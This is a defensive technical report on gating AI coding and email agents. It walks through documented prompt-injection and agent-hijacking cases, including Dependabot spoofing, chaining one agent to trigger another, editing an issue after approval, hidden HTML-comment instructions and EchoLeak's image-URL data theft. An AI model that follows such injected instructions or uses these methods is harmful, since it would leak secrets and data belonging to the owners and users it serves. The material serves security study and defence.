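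Attackers used this method against Kong Ingress Controller, a program that directs network traffic, in December 2024, according to BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot*. Lupin & Holmes' *First Week, First Hack* (2026) reports finding the same test in the repository of a package with 40 million weekly downloads. Neither case involved an AI agent.

Wiz showed that the method also works against claude-code-action when the owner has listed Dependabot in `allowed_bots`. The action rejected a run under the outsider's own name, then accepted one after the outsider brought in Dependabot. According to Wiz, owners allow Dependabot more often than they use the riskier bot settings, and several projects with over 1,000 stars allow it. OpenAI has removed Dependabot from the accounts that codex-action trusts.

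The usual fix is to check who created the pull request. zizmor's *Audit Rules*, the documentation for a program that scans workflow files, recommends this for most users. But BoostSecurity lists the creator's name as probably safe only when the event isn't an update to an existing pull request. An update can add someone else's code without changing the creator. zizmor's corrected example also requires the pull request to come from the project's own repository, where an outsider can't add code.

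Other bots may be open to the same misuse. BoostSecurity thinks any public App is a candidate if outsiders can prompt it to act and teams want to automate what follows. In January 2026, GitHub removed several Dependabot comment commands, which ended one variant of the attack but not the basic method.

### Empty allowlists that admitted everyone

An empty allowlist can mean that the owner wants to admit nobody, or that the owner hasn't set a restriction. Code that treats an empty list as unrestricted lets everyone in, which engineers call failing open.

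OpenClaw's plugin for Synology Chat, a messaging service that organisations run on their own servers, passed unauthorised senders' messages to the agent if the owner chose allowlist mode and left the list empty, according to GitLab's *GHSA-gw85-xp4q-5gp9* (2026). The sender still needed access to that Synology service, so an attacker was more likely to be a colleague or guest than a stranger on the internet.

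GitLab's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) describes a similar fault in the plugin for BlueBubbles, which connects to Apple's iMessage. This fault also affected pairing mode. An owner who approves people by pairing has little reason to fill in a list by hand, so an ordinary setup could have been open to anyone who sent a message. OpenClaw's developers fixed the BlueBubbles fault in version 2026.2.22, but that version introduced the Synology fault, which lasted until 2026.2.24.

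The remedy is to refuse everyone when the list is empty, and to make an owner who wants an open agent set an explicit value, such as the asterisk that OpenClaw's `open` mode requires. This also makes mistakes easier to notice, because the owner of an agent that wrongly refuses everyone will find out the first time they try to use it, while an agent that wrongly accepts everyone appears to work.

### Private approvals that counted in groups

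OpenClaw is supposed to keep approval for private messages separate from approval for groups. GitLab's *GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4* (2026) describes a flaw, present until version 2026.2.26, that let someone the owner had paired with for private messages pass a group's sender check without being on the group's list. In BlueBubbles groups, the flaw applied to reactions as well as messages.

The BlueBubbles advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026), treats the problem as limited because, under OpenClaw's trust model, the flaw was an inconsistency in authorization and didn't give the sender control of the host computer. That is fair for a personal assistant whose owner trusts everyone they have paired with. The flaw matters more if, for example, an owner lets a client question the agent in private but has a project group where only staff may give it orders. If the client is in that group, the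 flaw would let them start the agent in a conversation that includes the staff's messages.

To prevent this, the software can store each approval with the place it covers and check both. A single list of "approved people" omits the place, so each part of the program that reads the list has to rely on an assumption about what the owner agreed to.

### Using one agent to reach another

A gate can identify the sender correctly and still fail if an outsider controls another agent that can edit the sender's request. RyotaK described such an attack on repositories with two Claude workflows. Anyone could start the first, which sorted issues and had a token that could edit them. Only people with write access could start the second, which had far greater powers. An outsider who got the first agent to reveal its token could rewrite a maintainer's request after the maintainer had called the second agent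 but before that agent read it. The second agent would then follow the outsider's instructions, even though the gate had correctly approved the maintainer.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues gave its token this editing permission, so projects that copied the workflow had the first half of the chain. RyotaK points out that the permission, which Anthropic had treated as narrow, also lets someone delete other people's issues. Anthropic has since changed the action to ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, which closes the gap between when the gate checks a request and when the agent reads it.

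Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, found a more direct route in Google's repository for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent there sorted outsiders' pull requests and could label and comment on them. Another, which ran on Gemini, accepted commands only from people with a trusted role in the project. But the sorting agent posted its comments through adk-bot, an ordinary user account that Google's team had made a collaborator. If an outsider could get the sorting agent to post the command that triggered the Gemini agent, the identity check would accept it as a collaborator's request.

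Lisichkin tested this in a lab copy of the setup. The sorting agent ignored the first attempts, but it complied when the pull request presented the comment as a routine step in the project's procedure, and the Gemini agent started. Nobody had restricted the Gemini agent's shell commands, so Lisichkin could take its token and use it to edit comments and submit reviews. In a demonstration, this was enough to fake a record of a project member requesting an automated review and the reviewer approving the change. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, but it tightened the repository's security.

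Google's team had meanwhile added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed outsiders' issues and posted as adk-bot, and the other wrote code when a collaborator asked for a fix. The job that wrote fixes had a Google Cloud key and a long-lived token for adk-bot's account. It isn't publicly known whether that token could have changed the main code. Google said code from the repository had to pass an internal review before entering its codebase. The team had removed both workflows by 2 July 2026.

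Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The vulnerable agents were in production, but the first chain was tested in a lab. Another researcher had already made the live sorting agent print a test phrase, which shows that outsiders could steer it. There is no public evidence that anyone used the sorting agent to start the Gemini agent.

Chaining weakens a gate's main advantage, which is that an outsider can't get past it by persuasion. If an agent with a trusted role can be steered, the outsider gets through whenever they succeed in steering it. In the earlier invented example, one attempt in fifty steers the model. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once, whereas a working role check would reject all hundred.

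Lisichkin advises giving each agent its own narrowly limited identity instead of a person's account. A simple way to apply this is to treat an agent that reads outsiders' text as an outsider at every other gate. If a label starts a coding agent, the owner should leave that label off the list of those the sorting agent can add.

### Design rules and tests

Each of these failures suggests a rule, and a developer can test each rule by sending an event that should not start the agent.

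| Rule | The agent should not start when... |
|---|---|
| Look up permissions instead of trusting a name | an App that the owner never installed opens an issue |
| Compare permanent IDs | a stranger takes the display name of someone on the list |
| Check where the content came from, as well as who caused the latest event | a trusted bot updates an outsider's pull request |
| Refuse everyone if the list is empty | anyone sends a message before the owner has approved a sender |
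| Keep each approval to the place it covers | someone approved only for private messages writes in a group |
| Give an agent that reads outsiders' text no more standing than an outsider | that agent posts the command for a more powerful one |

A maintainer's request may start the agent, but the agent should not receive any text that someone edited after the maintainer made the request.

None of these tests needs a language model, so a developer can run them on every new version at almost no cost, and the same code will give the same result each time. Passing a prompt injection test gives no such assurance, because a model that resists one wording may follow another. Developers can also find some of these faults by scanning workflow files. zizmor, SonarSource and poutine all flag files that trust `github.actor` to identify a bot, and BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* describes poutine's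 rule. But a scanner that reads only workflow files would have missed the problem in Google's repository, because that problem depended on the role of adk-bot's account.

Each fault has a definite fix, but new faults keep appearing. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, 2026) analysed 180 GitHub issues and 162 Reddit posts about OpenClaw's security and concluded that the problems were recurring failures at trust boundaries, not isolated bugs. Suwansathit and colleagues similarly blame a design in which each part of the program makes its own decisions about trust. The repeated display-name and empty-list faults support both conclusions. If every adapter used one shared check, a single fix would reach all 15 services. A mistake in that check would also affect all 15, but developers would have only one piece of code to test.

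The advisories can't show whether identity faults are a bigger danger than prompt injection. Of the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 119 concern incoming messages and only 11 concern the text the model reads, where prompt injection takes effect. But people file advisories mostly about faults a developer can patch, and no patch to OpenClaw can guarantee that a model never follows injected text.

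## What does a gate achieve when a trusted person starts the agent on a stranger's text?

Even a gate that identifies everyone correctly checks only the person who starts the run, and the agent may then read text by other people. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow in which anyone could start the coding agent Cline by writing "@cline" in an issue comment, and the agent then read the issue. They suggest fixing this by accepting the command only from the repository's owner and the organisation's members. That would stop strangers from starting the agent, but when a member types "@cline" under a stranger's issue, the agent still reads what the stranger wrote.

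### Permission to ask and trust in the text

The main objection to trigger gates generalises this example:

1. A gate checks who started the run.
2. Agents are useful largely because they read what other people wrote.
3. A model can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from instructions in the text it reads.
4. So a run that the gate rightly allows can still follow an outsider's instructions.

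Authorizing a request is different from trusting its content. A gate can establish that a maintainer may ask the agent to fix a particular issue, but that doesn't make it safe for the agent to obey every sentence in the issue. If the outsider who wrote the issue steers the agent, they can use its permissions without the gate ever checking whether they're authorized.

The conclusion is correct, but it applies less to approval gates, where a person can read the text first. It also applies less to agents that read little text from outsiders, such as one that carries out a task its owner typed.

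The argument also doesn't show how often such attacks happen. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from readers but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 24 addressed a triage, review or testing agent the project ran, and 19 addressed any coding agent that might read the item, which could include one a maintainer starts by hand. They didn't search for attacks in visible text, so the true number is higher.

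### How an outsider could change an issue after a maintainer approved it

On 19 May 2025, GitHub released a public preview of a coding agent for Copilot, its AI assistant. A maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which writes the code on a new branch and opens a pull request. Two days later Khan, who went on to find the flaw in Cline's workflow, reported how an outsider could exploit such an assignment. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes the attack.

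The outsider opens an issue with a reasonable request, such as Khan's for a document on human-friendly software development. The maintainer reads it, finds nothing wrong, and assigns it to Copilot. Before Copilot reads the issue, the outsider replaces the text. Khan's replacement included a link whose address contained a request for a workflow that would give the repository's secrets to code Khan controlled. The outsider then restores the original text and deletes the record of the edit. All this could happen within seconds, and the maintainer would see only the harmless issue they had approved.

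GitHub had anticipated that Copilot might write a dangerous workflow, so it required someone with write access to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered, but not runs that other people triggered. Once the maintainer had assigned the issue and Copilot had put the new workflow on its branch, the outsider needed nothing more from the maintainer. They could open a pull request against that branch and start the workflow, which had access to the secrets and a token that could change the code.

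Khan distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check from text that nobody could check. A maintainer who inspected every link in an issue might find instructions in a web address, but even retrieving the raw text through GitHub's API wouldn't reveal instructions that the outsider hadn't added yet.

The Hacker News (2026) reports a later attack, found by the security company Orca, in which instructions hidden in an issue could take control of Copilot inside a codespace, GitHub's online development environment. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has fixed the flaw.

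### Tying the approval to one version

Security engineers call the gap that Khan exploited a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, in which something changes after a person or program checks it but before the software uses it.

GitHub blocked the two stages of the attack separately. Within two days of Khan's report, it stopped pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting `pull_request_target` workflows. In July 2025, it closed the gap between assignment and reading. Khan doesn't explain how, but according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, Copilot now receives the title, description and comments as they stand at the time of assignment, so later edits should make no difference. In December, GitHub also limited `pull_request_target` to the workflow files on a project's default branch.

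BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes an independent discovery of the Copilot flaw, with a gap of about three seconds. It also describes similar flaws in software that doesn't use a language model. At NVIDIA, a maintainer would comment "/ok to test" on an outsider's pull request, and a bot would copy the code into the project's repository for testing. An outsider could push different code between the comment and the copy. NVIDIA now requires the comment to include the commit's hash, an identifier that changes if the code does. GitHub's code reviews provide the same protection automatically, because the event for each review records which commit the reviewer was looking at.

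An issue has no commit hash, so the software can instead save a copy of the text at approval, or reject text that someone edited afterwards, as Anthropic's action now does. Comparing times is easy to get wrong. In 2024, the Jupyter Notebook project added a check for code pushed after a maintainer's comment. The check looked for the time of the last push in the wrong part of GitHub's reply, found nothing, and let the run go ahead. The researcher who reported the original problem had reviewed the fix, but the mistake remained until BoostSecurity found it in 2025.

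A frozen issue can still lead the agent to text that isn't frozen. If the issue links to a web page, the page's owner can change the instructions there after the maintainer approves the issue but before the agent opens the page.

### Timers that read a stranger's backlog

When a timer starts the agent, nobody looks at the text first. The owner who set the timer is trusted, but anyone may have written the issues and comments that have accumulated since the last run, as in the scheduled Gemini workflow that Wang and colleagues examined.

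GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in June that users can write a prompt once and have Copilot carry it out every hour, day or week, or whenever someone opens an issue or pull request. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, these automations work only in private and internal repositories, and by default they ignore events caused by people without write access. This stops those people from starting a run by opening an issue. But the check doesn't apply to runs started by a timer, so if a weekly prompt tells Copilot to go through the week's issues, Copilot can still read issues those people wrote.

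Hostile text can be posted long before a trusted run reads it. When Nakibly and Babo rechecked their 43 attacks in November 2026, 34 were still online with the hidden text intact, some months old. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text. A gate that refuses the outsider's event also leaves the text in place, where a later run can read it.

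At the average rate in that study, an agent that reads 100 new items every night would have about a 1% chance of reading a hidden attack in a year. But the average is a poor guide for well-known projects. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks between March and August 2026.

### When one agent's output could start another

An agent can also be the trusted party that starts a run, as the sorting agent in Google's Agent Development Kit repository could have been. GitHub often prevents this because, according to its page *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a job causes with its own token don't start another workflow.

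Suppose a coding agent starts when someone adds the label "ready". A steered triage agent can start it by adding the label with a personal access token, which belongs to a user's account, but not with its job's token. Google's sorting agent posted through a user account, so the restriction on job tokens didn't protect the project.

GitHub presents the rule as a way to keep workflows from triggering themselves endlessly, so its value against attackers is a side effect. Despite the rule, a job's token can still start workflows that accept "dispatch" events, which are direct requests to run them. If the job opens or updates a pull request, GitHub also creates any resulting runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. An owner who wants to keep a triage agent from starting other agents should therefore give it only the job's token, without permission to send dispatch events.

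The rule doesn't control what a later run reads. A steered agent can use its job's token to post a comment, and another agent can read that comment when a maintainer or timer starts a new run. Some projects rely on their agents reading each other's comments. Nakibly and Babo found 178 projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a marker, waits eight seconds, and rereads the thread to see whether another agent claimed it first.

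Anyone who can comment can type the same kind of marker. In ten projects, some markers recorded that a change had approval, was ready to merge or had bypassed a check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copying a project's real markers, and they didn't test whether the software that read the markers checked who had posted them. They advise checking who posted a marker and granting permissions through something only maintainers can set, such as a label.

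### What a human start adds

A person who has to start each run may notice that something is wrong, as a maintainer probably would have in the attack on Cline. But sometimes the agent reads text that the person doesn't see. One of the Gemini CLI attacks looked like a report about special characters in API keys. A hidden HTML comment in it told the project's agent for finding duplicate issues to copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might reveal it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) also found that human reviewers could miss hidden text in issues that still reached an assistant.

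Removing text that GitHub doesn't display brings what the agent reads closer to what the person sees. Copilot's software filters out HTML comments, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. In Nakibly and Babo's offline replays, this filtering stopped the few attacks that had worked. It would not have stopped Khan's attack, which used a link's address. Instructions in image descriptions also worked against Copilot until GitHub blocked them.

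Requiring a person to start each run also slows down repeated attempts. With an open trigger, an attacker can try one wording after another. At the invented success rate of one in fifty used earlier, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. If a maintainer started the agent on only five of them, that chance would fall to about 10%. The attacker can improve the odds by practising elsewhere. The assistant in the penetration tests was open to the public and gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so attackers could refine their wording in their own repositories before approaching a target.

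When a person starts the agent, their name also goes on record. According to GitHub's *Application card*, each of Copilot's commits names the person who started the task as co-author and links to a log of the session. The log could help investigators after an attack like Khan's, in which the outsider had erased the edit to the issue. But the person named as starting the agent may not be the one who gave it the harmful instruction. On a scheduled run, the commit names whoever created the automation, who may never have seen the text. GitHub doesn't let that person approve the resulting pull request, so if the project requires an approval, someone else has to give it.

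### Filtering what the agent reads by its author

The identity test can also apply to each piece of text the agent reads. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this through a setting called `min-integrity`, the content filter that owners of triage agents may have to loosen. When the agent requests an issue or comment, a gateway between the agent and GitHub checks where the item came from. If the item is below the level the owner has chosen, the gateway removes it before the model sees it and logs the removal. The owner can choose from four levels, each of which also admits everything in the levels above it.

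| Level | What it admits |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots, and pull requests that don't come from forks |
| `unapproved` | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Everything except content from blocked users |

Public repositories use `approved` by default, while private ones have no filter unless the owner adds one. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends `merged` for agents that review or restructure code and suggests `unapproved` for triage agents.

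This filter is the most direct reply to the objection, because a maintainer can start the agent on a long discussion and the agent will see the colleagues' comments without the strangers'. Nakibly and Babo found 43 real attacks, and an agent that fetched its text through a filter set to `unapproved` would not have seen the 29 that came from accounts with no recorded association with the project. Another 13 came from the repository owner's own account, and the last came from an account that no longer exists. But the agent would also have missed every honest bug report from people with no association, and a public triage agent is often there to read those reports.

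A maintainer can let one report through by adding an approval label or, if the owners have turned on the feature, a thumbs-up. The maintainer then vouches for that item without trusting everything its author writes. This could reopen the gap between check and use, because GitHub's rules for calculating an item's level don't mention when someone last edited it. Unless the software checks this elsewhere, an outsider could get a harmless issue approved, change it, and keep the approval.

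Filtering by author also keeps the markers and instructions that projects write for their own agents, which removing all hidden text would delete. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote.

The filter can still admit an untrusted person's words when they come from a trusted account. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post comments that count as approved. A trusted account can also pass on an outsider's words. The owner of a small Discord game had a coding agent implement feature requests that a bot filed as issues on players' behalf. One player's request contained a hidden instruction to award that player a million points whenever someone used the new command, and to keep this secret during review. A check on the issue's author would have assessed the bot, not the player.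 The same could happen if Copilot, which GitHub's filter trusts by default, repeated a stranger's text in a comment.

A person's standing in a repository is also weak evidence of whether a visitor should trust them. Eleven of the 43 attacks were issues that one account had opened in its own repositories. The issues contained instructions for any agent working on them to follow the account and star its projects. A filter based on standing would have rated the author as the owner, even though the intended victims were other people's agents.

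### When the approver can't judge the text

Some hostile requests would pass all these checks. An outsider can openly ask for a change that looks reasonable, such as adding a package the maintainer has never heard of. If the maintainer can't tell that the package is malicious, neither reading the request nor freezing its text will help. An approval label would make things worse, because the filter would then treat the request as trusted.

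The approver may find it easier to judge the agent's output than the stranger's text. Khan's issue asked for a document, but Copilot's branch also contained a workflow file, which a maintainer could have noticed without seeing the instruction behind it. However, a review only helps if it comes before the harm, and the outsider in Khan's attack could start the workflow without waiting for one. BoostSecurity recommends storing sensitive secrets in a protected environment, so that a job can't use them until a named reviewer agrees. This gives the project another chance to stop a malicious workflow that has already reached a trusted branch, as long as the reviewer doesn't approve out of habit.

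An owner can also plan for the approver to be wrong. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, which is designed on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The system keeps credentials out of the agent's container and holds the agent's proposed changes until other software has checked them. These protections apply equally to a maintainer's request and a stranger's, so they don't depend on anyone having judged the text correctly.

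## Can an email agent be gated when anyone can write to it?

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so an agent that handles email will regularly receive text from strangers. What a trigger gate can do about this depends on what starts the agent.

A mail-started agent runs whenever a message arrives. A company might use one behind its support address to answer customers, or behind its invoice address to copy amounts into its accounts. An owner-started agent runs when its owner asks for something, such as a summary of the week's mail, and then searches the mailbox for what it needs. A gate can block a stranger's message from starting a mail-started agent. An owner-started agent may still read a stranger's email, because the gate only controls who starts the agent, and the owner is allowed to.

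### What can a sender check prove?

Gating an email agent requires evidence of who sent each message. The "From" address is weak evidence because the sender's software can put any address there. Mail servers add three checks, which rely on records published by the owner of the domain (the part of an address after the @).

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message, and the recipient's server checks the signature against a published key. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks whether the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees.

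| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "From" address | Nothing by itself | Anyone can write any address |
| SPF pass | The sending server may send mail for the domain in the return address | The return address can differ from the "From" address |
| DKIM pass | A domain signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts | The signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" address |
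| DMARC pass | SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the "From" address | Who at that domain wrote the message, and whether to trust them |
| Known contact | The owner has chosen to trust this address | Whether the message really came from it |

A gate needs both a DMARC pass, to help authenticate the sender, and a list of known contacts, to check whether that sender is authorized. A stranger who registers a domain one letter away from a supplier's can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and so can anyone with a free Gmail account, but neither would be on the list. Without DMARC, a stranger could get past the list by putting a listed address in the "From" line, much as a false display name fooled the agent Ash on Discord.

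These checks also reject some legitimate mail. Forwarding often breaks SPF because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break a DKIM signature. Mail servers usually record the results of these checks in a header, which a sender can forge, so the agent's software must read only the results its own mail server recorded.

An email can pass the usual spoofing checks and still carry an attacker's instructions. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) warns that an attacker could trick an assistant into sending phishing links to its user's colleagues. Those messages would pass the checks because they would come from the user's real account. If the colleagues had agents that start on email from known contacts, the hijacked assistant could start those agents too.

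The model may still refuse a hostile request from a trusted address. In *ClawSafety* (2026), the agent refused emails asking for passwords or keys, however senior the sender. When an email from a team's treasurer asked for a settings change, the agent compared it with five other files, found that they contradicted it, and flagged a likely fraud. But it accepted a false bank number after the testers planted the number in five places, including meeting notes and an audit trail, and sent a casual reminder from the trusted sender. An attacker with one stolen email account would find it hard to plant all of that.

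### Workflows that a stranger's message can start

n8n is a platform for connecting apps into automated workflows, which an email, chat message or web form can start. Its accounts control who can edit a workflow or run it by hand. They don't control who can start a workflow by sending it an email.

Fendley and colleagues built JAW, a program that looks for agents on GitHub and n8n that outsiders could hijack. JAW first works out whether an outsider's event could meet every condition between the trigger and the agent. It then runs the workflow in a test environment with fake credentials to see which of the outsider's text reaches the model and which tools the agent can use. Finally, a model repeatedly rewrites an attack, using the results of earlier attempts. An attack counted as a hijack only if it produced a harmful result, such as a fake credential appearing where an outsider could read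 it.

Besides the 4,174 hijackable GitHub workflows, the researchers found eight hijackable n8n templates out of 9,154. They describe two of these templates, both started by a message. One is a chatbot connected to a database, where an outsider's message could run the attacker's database commands, and the other is a Telegram bot, where a message could run shell commands.

JAW also models email as a trigger and treats the sender's address, headers, body and attachments as text the attacker controls. But Fendley and colleagues don't name any hijacked workflow that an email started, so their results don't show how often email agents can be hijacked. The low count for n8n isn't very reassuring, because templates are examples for people to copy, and their safety depends on what each person connects to them.

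Another of their experiments suggests that attackers benefit from knowing a trigger's conditions. A version of JAW that had to guess the conditions failed on eight of nine combinations of GitHub workflow and model. Anyone can read these conditions in a public repository, whereas an email agent's rules are usually private. But that secrecy doesn't help if the agent answers all mail, because there is no condition to guess.

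In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) connected 63 email agent applications to test mailboxes and sent each one hostile emails. They later added models from 2026. The attacker needed to know only the victim's address. Every application eventually exposed planted private information with each of the six models tested. On Gmail this took an average of 1.84 attempts, a success rate of about 54%.

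The emails imitated fault reports from the mail system, so forwarding or deleting messages looked like a repair. In a separate set of 480 controlled trials, this method worked 74% of the time, compared with 5–8% for four standard injections that told the agent to do something else. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may resist better. But an attacker who fails can simply send another email, so even a much lower success rate could be enough. A gate that accepted only known senders would have kept these emails from triggering an agent that starts when mail arrives.

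### How EchoLeak got past an employees-only assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an owner-started agent. It answers employees' questions by searching the mail, files and chats they can access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use a single email to steal data through Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

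The email read like guidance for a human employee and never mentioned AI, which got it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. It covered many everyday topics, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it when answering an ordinary question. Its instructions were to put the most sensitive information available into a web address and not to mention the email.

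The employee only had to ask Copilot a normal work question. Copilot found the outsider's email in its search and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen information, and the employee's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

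Copilot was already gated so that only employees could use it, and according to Microsoft, each request runs with the permissions of the person who makes it. The employee was allowed to ask the question and to see the information that leaked. Restricting Copilot to a few senior people would have exposed fewer employees to the attack, but those people would probably have had access to the most valuable data.

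Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's cofounder described Copilot as scanning mail in the background. If the attack started that way, the email itself would be the trigger, and checking its sender could have stopped the run. But in Ravia's more technical account, Copilot retrieves the email in response to a question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) also assume in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published accounts, that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

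Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found further problems in May, and completed the fix on its own servers before Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. According to Reddy and Gujral, it began removing some kinds of link and embedded images from outside content. It also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. More generally, Microsoft uses ordinary code to block known routes for leaking data, because it expects some injections to get through. These measures limit what Copilot reads and how data can leave, regardless of who asks the question.

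Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* Q&A page attributes the attack to the default configuration and says organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. Microsoft may have added that option after the discovery. Either way, the setting works by hiding the outsider's text from Copilot.

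### Later attacks through invitations and email

Attackers can also reach an agent through calendar invitations. In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that an attacker could hide instructions in an email or meeting invitation sent to a user of Google's assistant Gemini. When the user asked about their mail or events, the instructions could make Gemini switch on a home appliance or start a video recording of the user. Google responded with new protections.

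SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports a similar flaw, found by Miggo Security. The attacker put instructions in an invitation's description, and a routine question about the user's schedule could then lead Gemini to expose private meeting details. The attack no longer works, but it shows why an owner who filters email by sender should also filter invitations, which some calendars add before the user accepts them.

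Copilot remains a target. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three new methods for stealing data, collectively called ReLeak. Attackers have also begun to put prompt injections in ordinary phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both human readers and their AI assistants.

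### Four policies and the services they would break

The owner of an email agent can restrict who starts the agent, what it reads, what it can send or what data it holds. Each restriction works for some services but makes others unworkable.

| Policy | Suits | Would break |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on known senders | An assistant that takes orders from its owner, or an internal help desk | Public support, sales enquiries and job applications |
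| Draft replies without sending them | A busy person's own inbox | Instant replies and high-volume support |
| Hide outside mail from the agent | Questions about internal projects | Sales, purchasing, recruitment and travel planning |
| Let strangers start only an agent with no private data | General questions and sorting mail | Order tracking, refunds and account changes |

**Known senders.** If an agent accepts mail only from a list of known senders, the business can have a person answer each stranger's first message and then add the sender to the list. Regular customers would then get quick answers, but the business would be trusting everything they later send because of one message. The list also doesn't protect an agent started by its owner unless the software hides unknown senders' mail when the agent searches the mailbox.

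In Microsoft Outlook, Copilot can write a reply, but the user has to approve and send it. Most email agents leave out this step. Wu and colleagues found that 57 of their 63 applications acted without asking the user to confirm, and only six required confirmation for sensitive actions. Confirmation takes more time as the amount of mail grows. If a support desk got 500 emails a day and a person spent one minute checking each draft, the checks would take more than eight hours.

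Requiring approval to send a reply does not prevent every leak. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but data leaked through an image. An attacker may also want only to mislead the owner, which requires no outgoing mail. In Wu and colleagues' controlled trials, attempts to make the agent show its user a false message succeeded 79% of the time.

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule Microsoft is testing that hides outside email from Copilot. The rule is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, Microsoft 365 compares each sender's domain with the organisation's own domains, and Copilot can no longer find or use messages from any other domain. People can still read those messages in their inboxes. The rule also covers old messages, so an employee may get a different answer to the same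 question after the rule is turned on.

The test for outside mail is crude. Mail from a sister company counts as external even if the two companies have formally linked their Microsoft systems. By the same test, a stranger's message forwarded by a colleague would presumably count as internal. Office 365 IT Pros suggest applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives, which would preserve Copilot's usefulness for everyone else but leave those users' data exposed. Microsoft (2026) has postponed the general release from July 2026 to late January 2027.

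Reddy and Gujral propose a less drastic version, in which the assistant uses internal sources by default and reads outside mail only when the user explicitly asks. A buyer could still ask for a summary of a supplier's offer, but a question about leave would no longer bring up a stranger's email. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed under this rule, although they didn't test it. To protect the buyer too, the assistant would have to keep internal files out of the run that reads the offer.

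An organisation could instead quarantine only messages that look hostile. Collab365's *Microsoft adds email prompt injection protection to Defender* reports that a preview feature announced in July 2026 isolates emails containing malicious instructions for AI before delivery. This would break fewer services than blocking by sender, but it depends on recognising the attack, and EchoLeak got past a filter built to do that. Wu and colleagues tried four popular spam and phishing classifiers on 120 of their hostile emails, and none flagged more than 11. Those classifiers weren't designed to detect prompt injection, so Microsoft's feature may do better.

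Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta, which combines private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A public support agent has to read strangers' mail and usually has to reply, so private data is the easiest of the three to remove. The agent could still use published pages to answer questions about opening hours or product features. It should reply only to messages that pass DMARC, because an attacker could otherwise forge a victim's address and make the agent send the victim unwanted mail.

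A customer who wants a refund needs an agent that can see their order. The public email agent can reply with a link to the company's website, where the customer logs in and starts a separate agent with access to their records. This adds a step for the customer, but the company no longer has to treat an email address as proof of identity. The public agent shouldn't forward the original email, because the second agent would then read a stranger's text while it has access to private data. It can pass on a fixed category such as "refund" and let the customer explain the rest after logging in.

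## How do limits on a running agent work, and where do they fail?

A run-time limit can work even if everyone has misjudged the sender. For example, a public support agent that holds no private data can't leak any. Owners can also restrict a running agent's tools, credentials, network access and outputs, or check each action before it takes effect. GitHub Agentic Workflows combines several of these limits, and GitHub has published the design in some detail.

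### Tools, credentials and network access

In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every program can read the same environment variables and configuration files. GitHub warns that a steered agent with a shell could search these files for credentials, then upload what it finds or post it in an issue. Agentic Workflows divides the job into compartments, so the agent has less to find and fewer ways to send it out.

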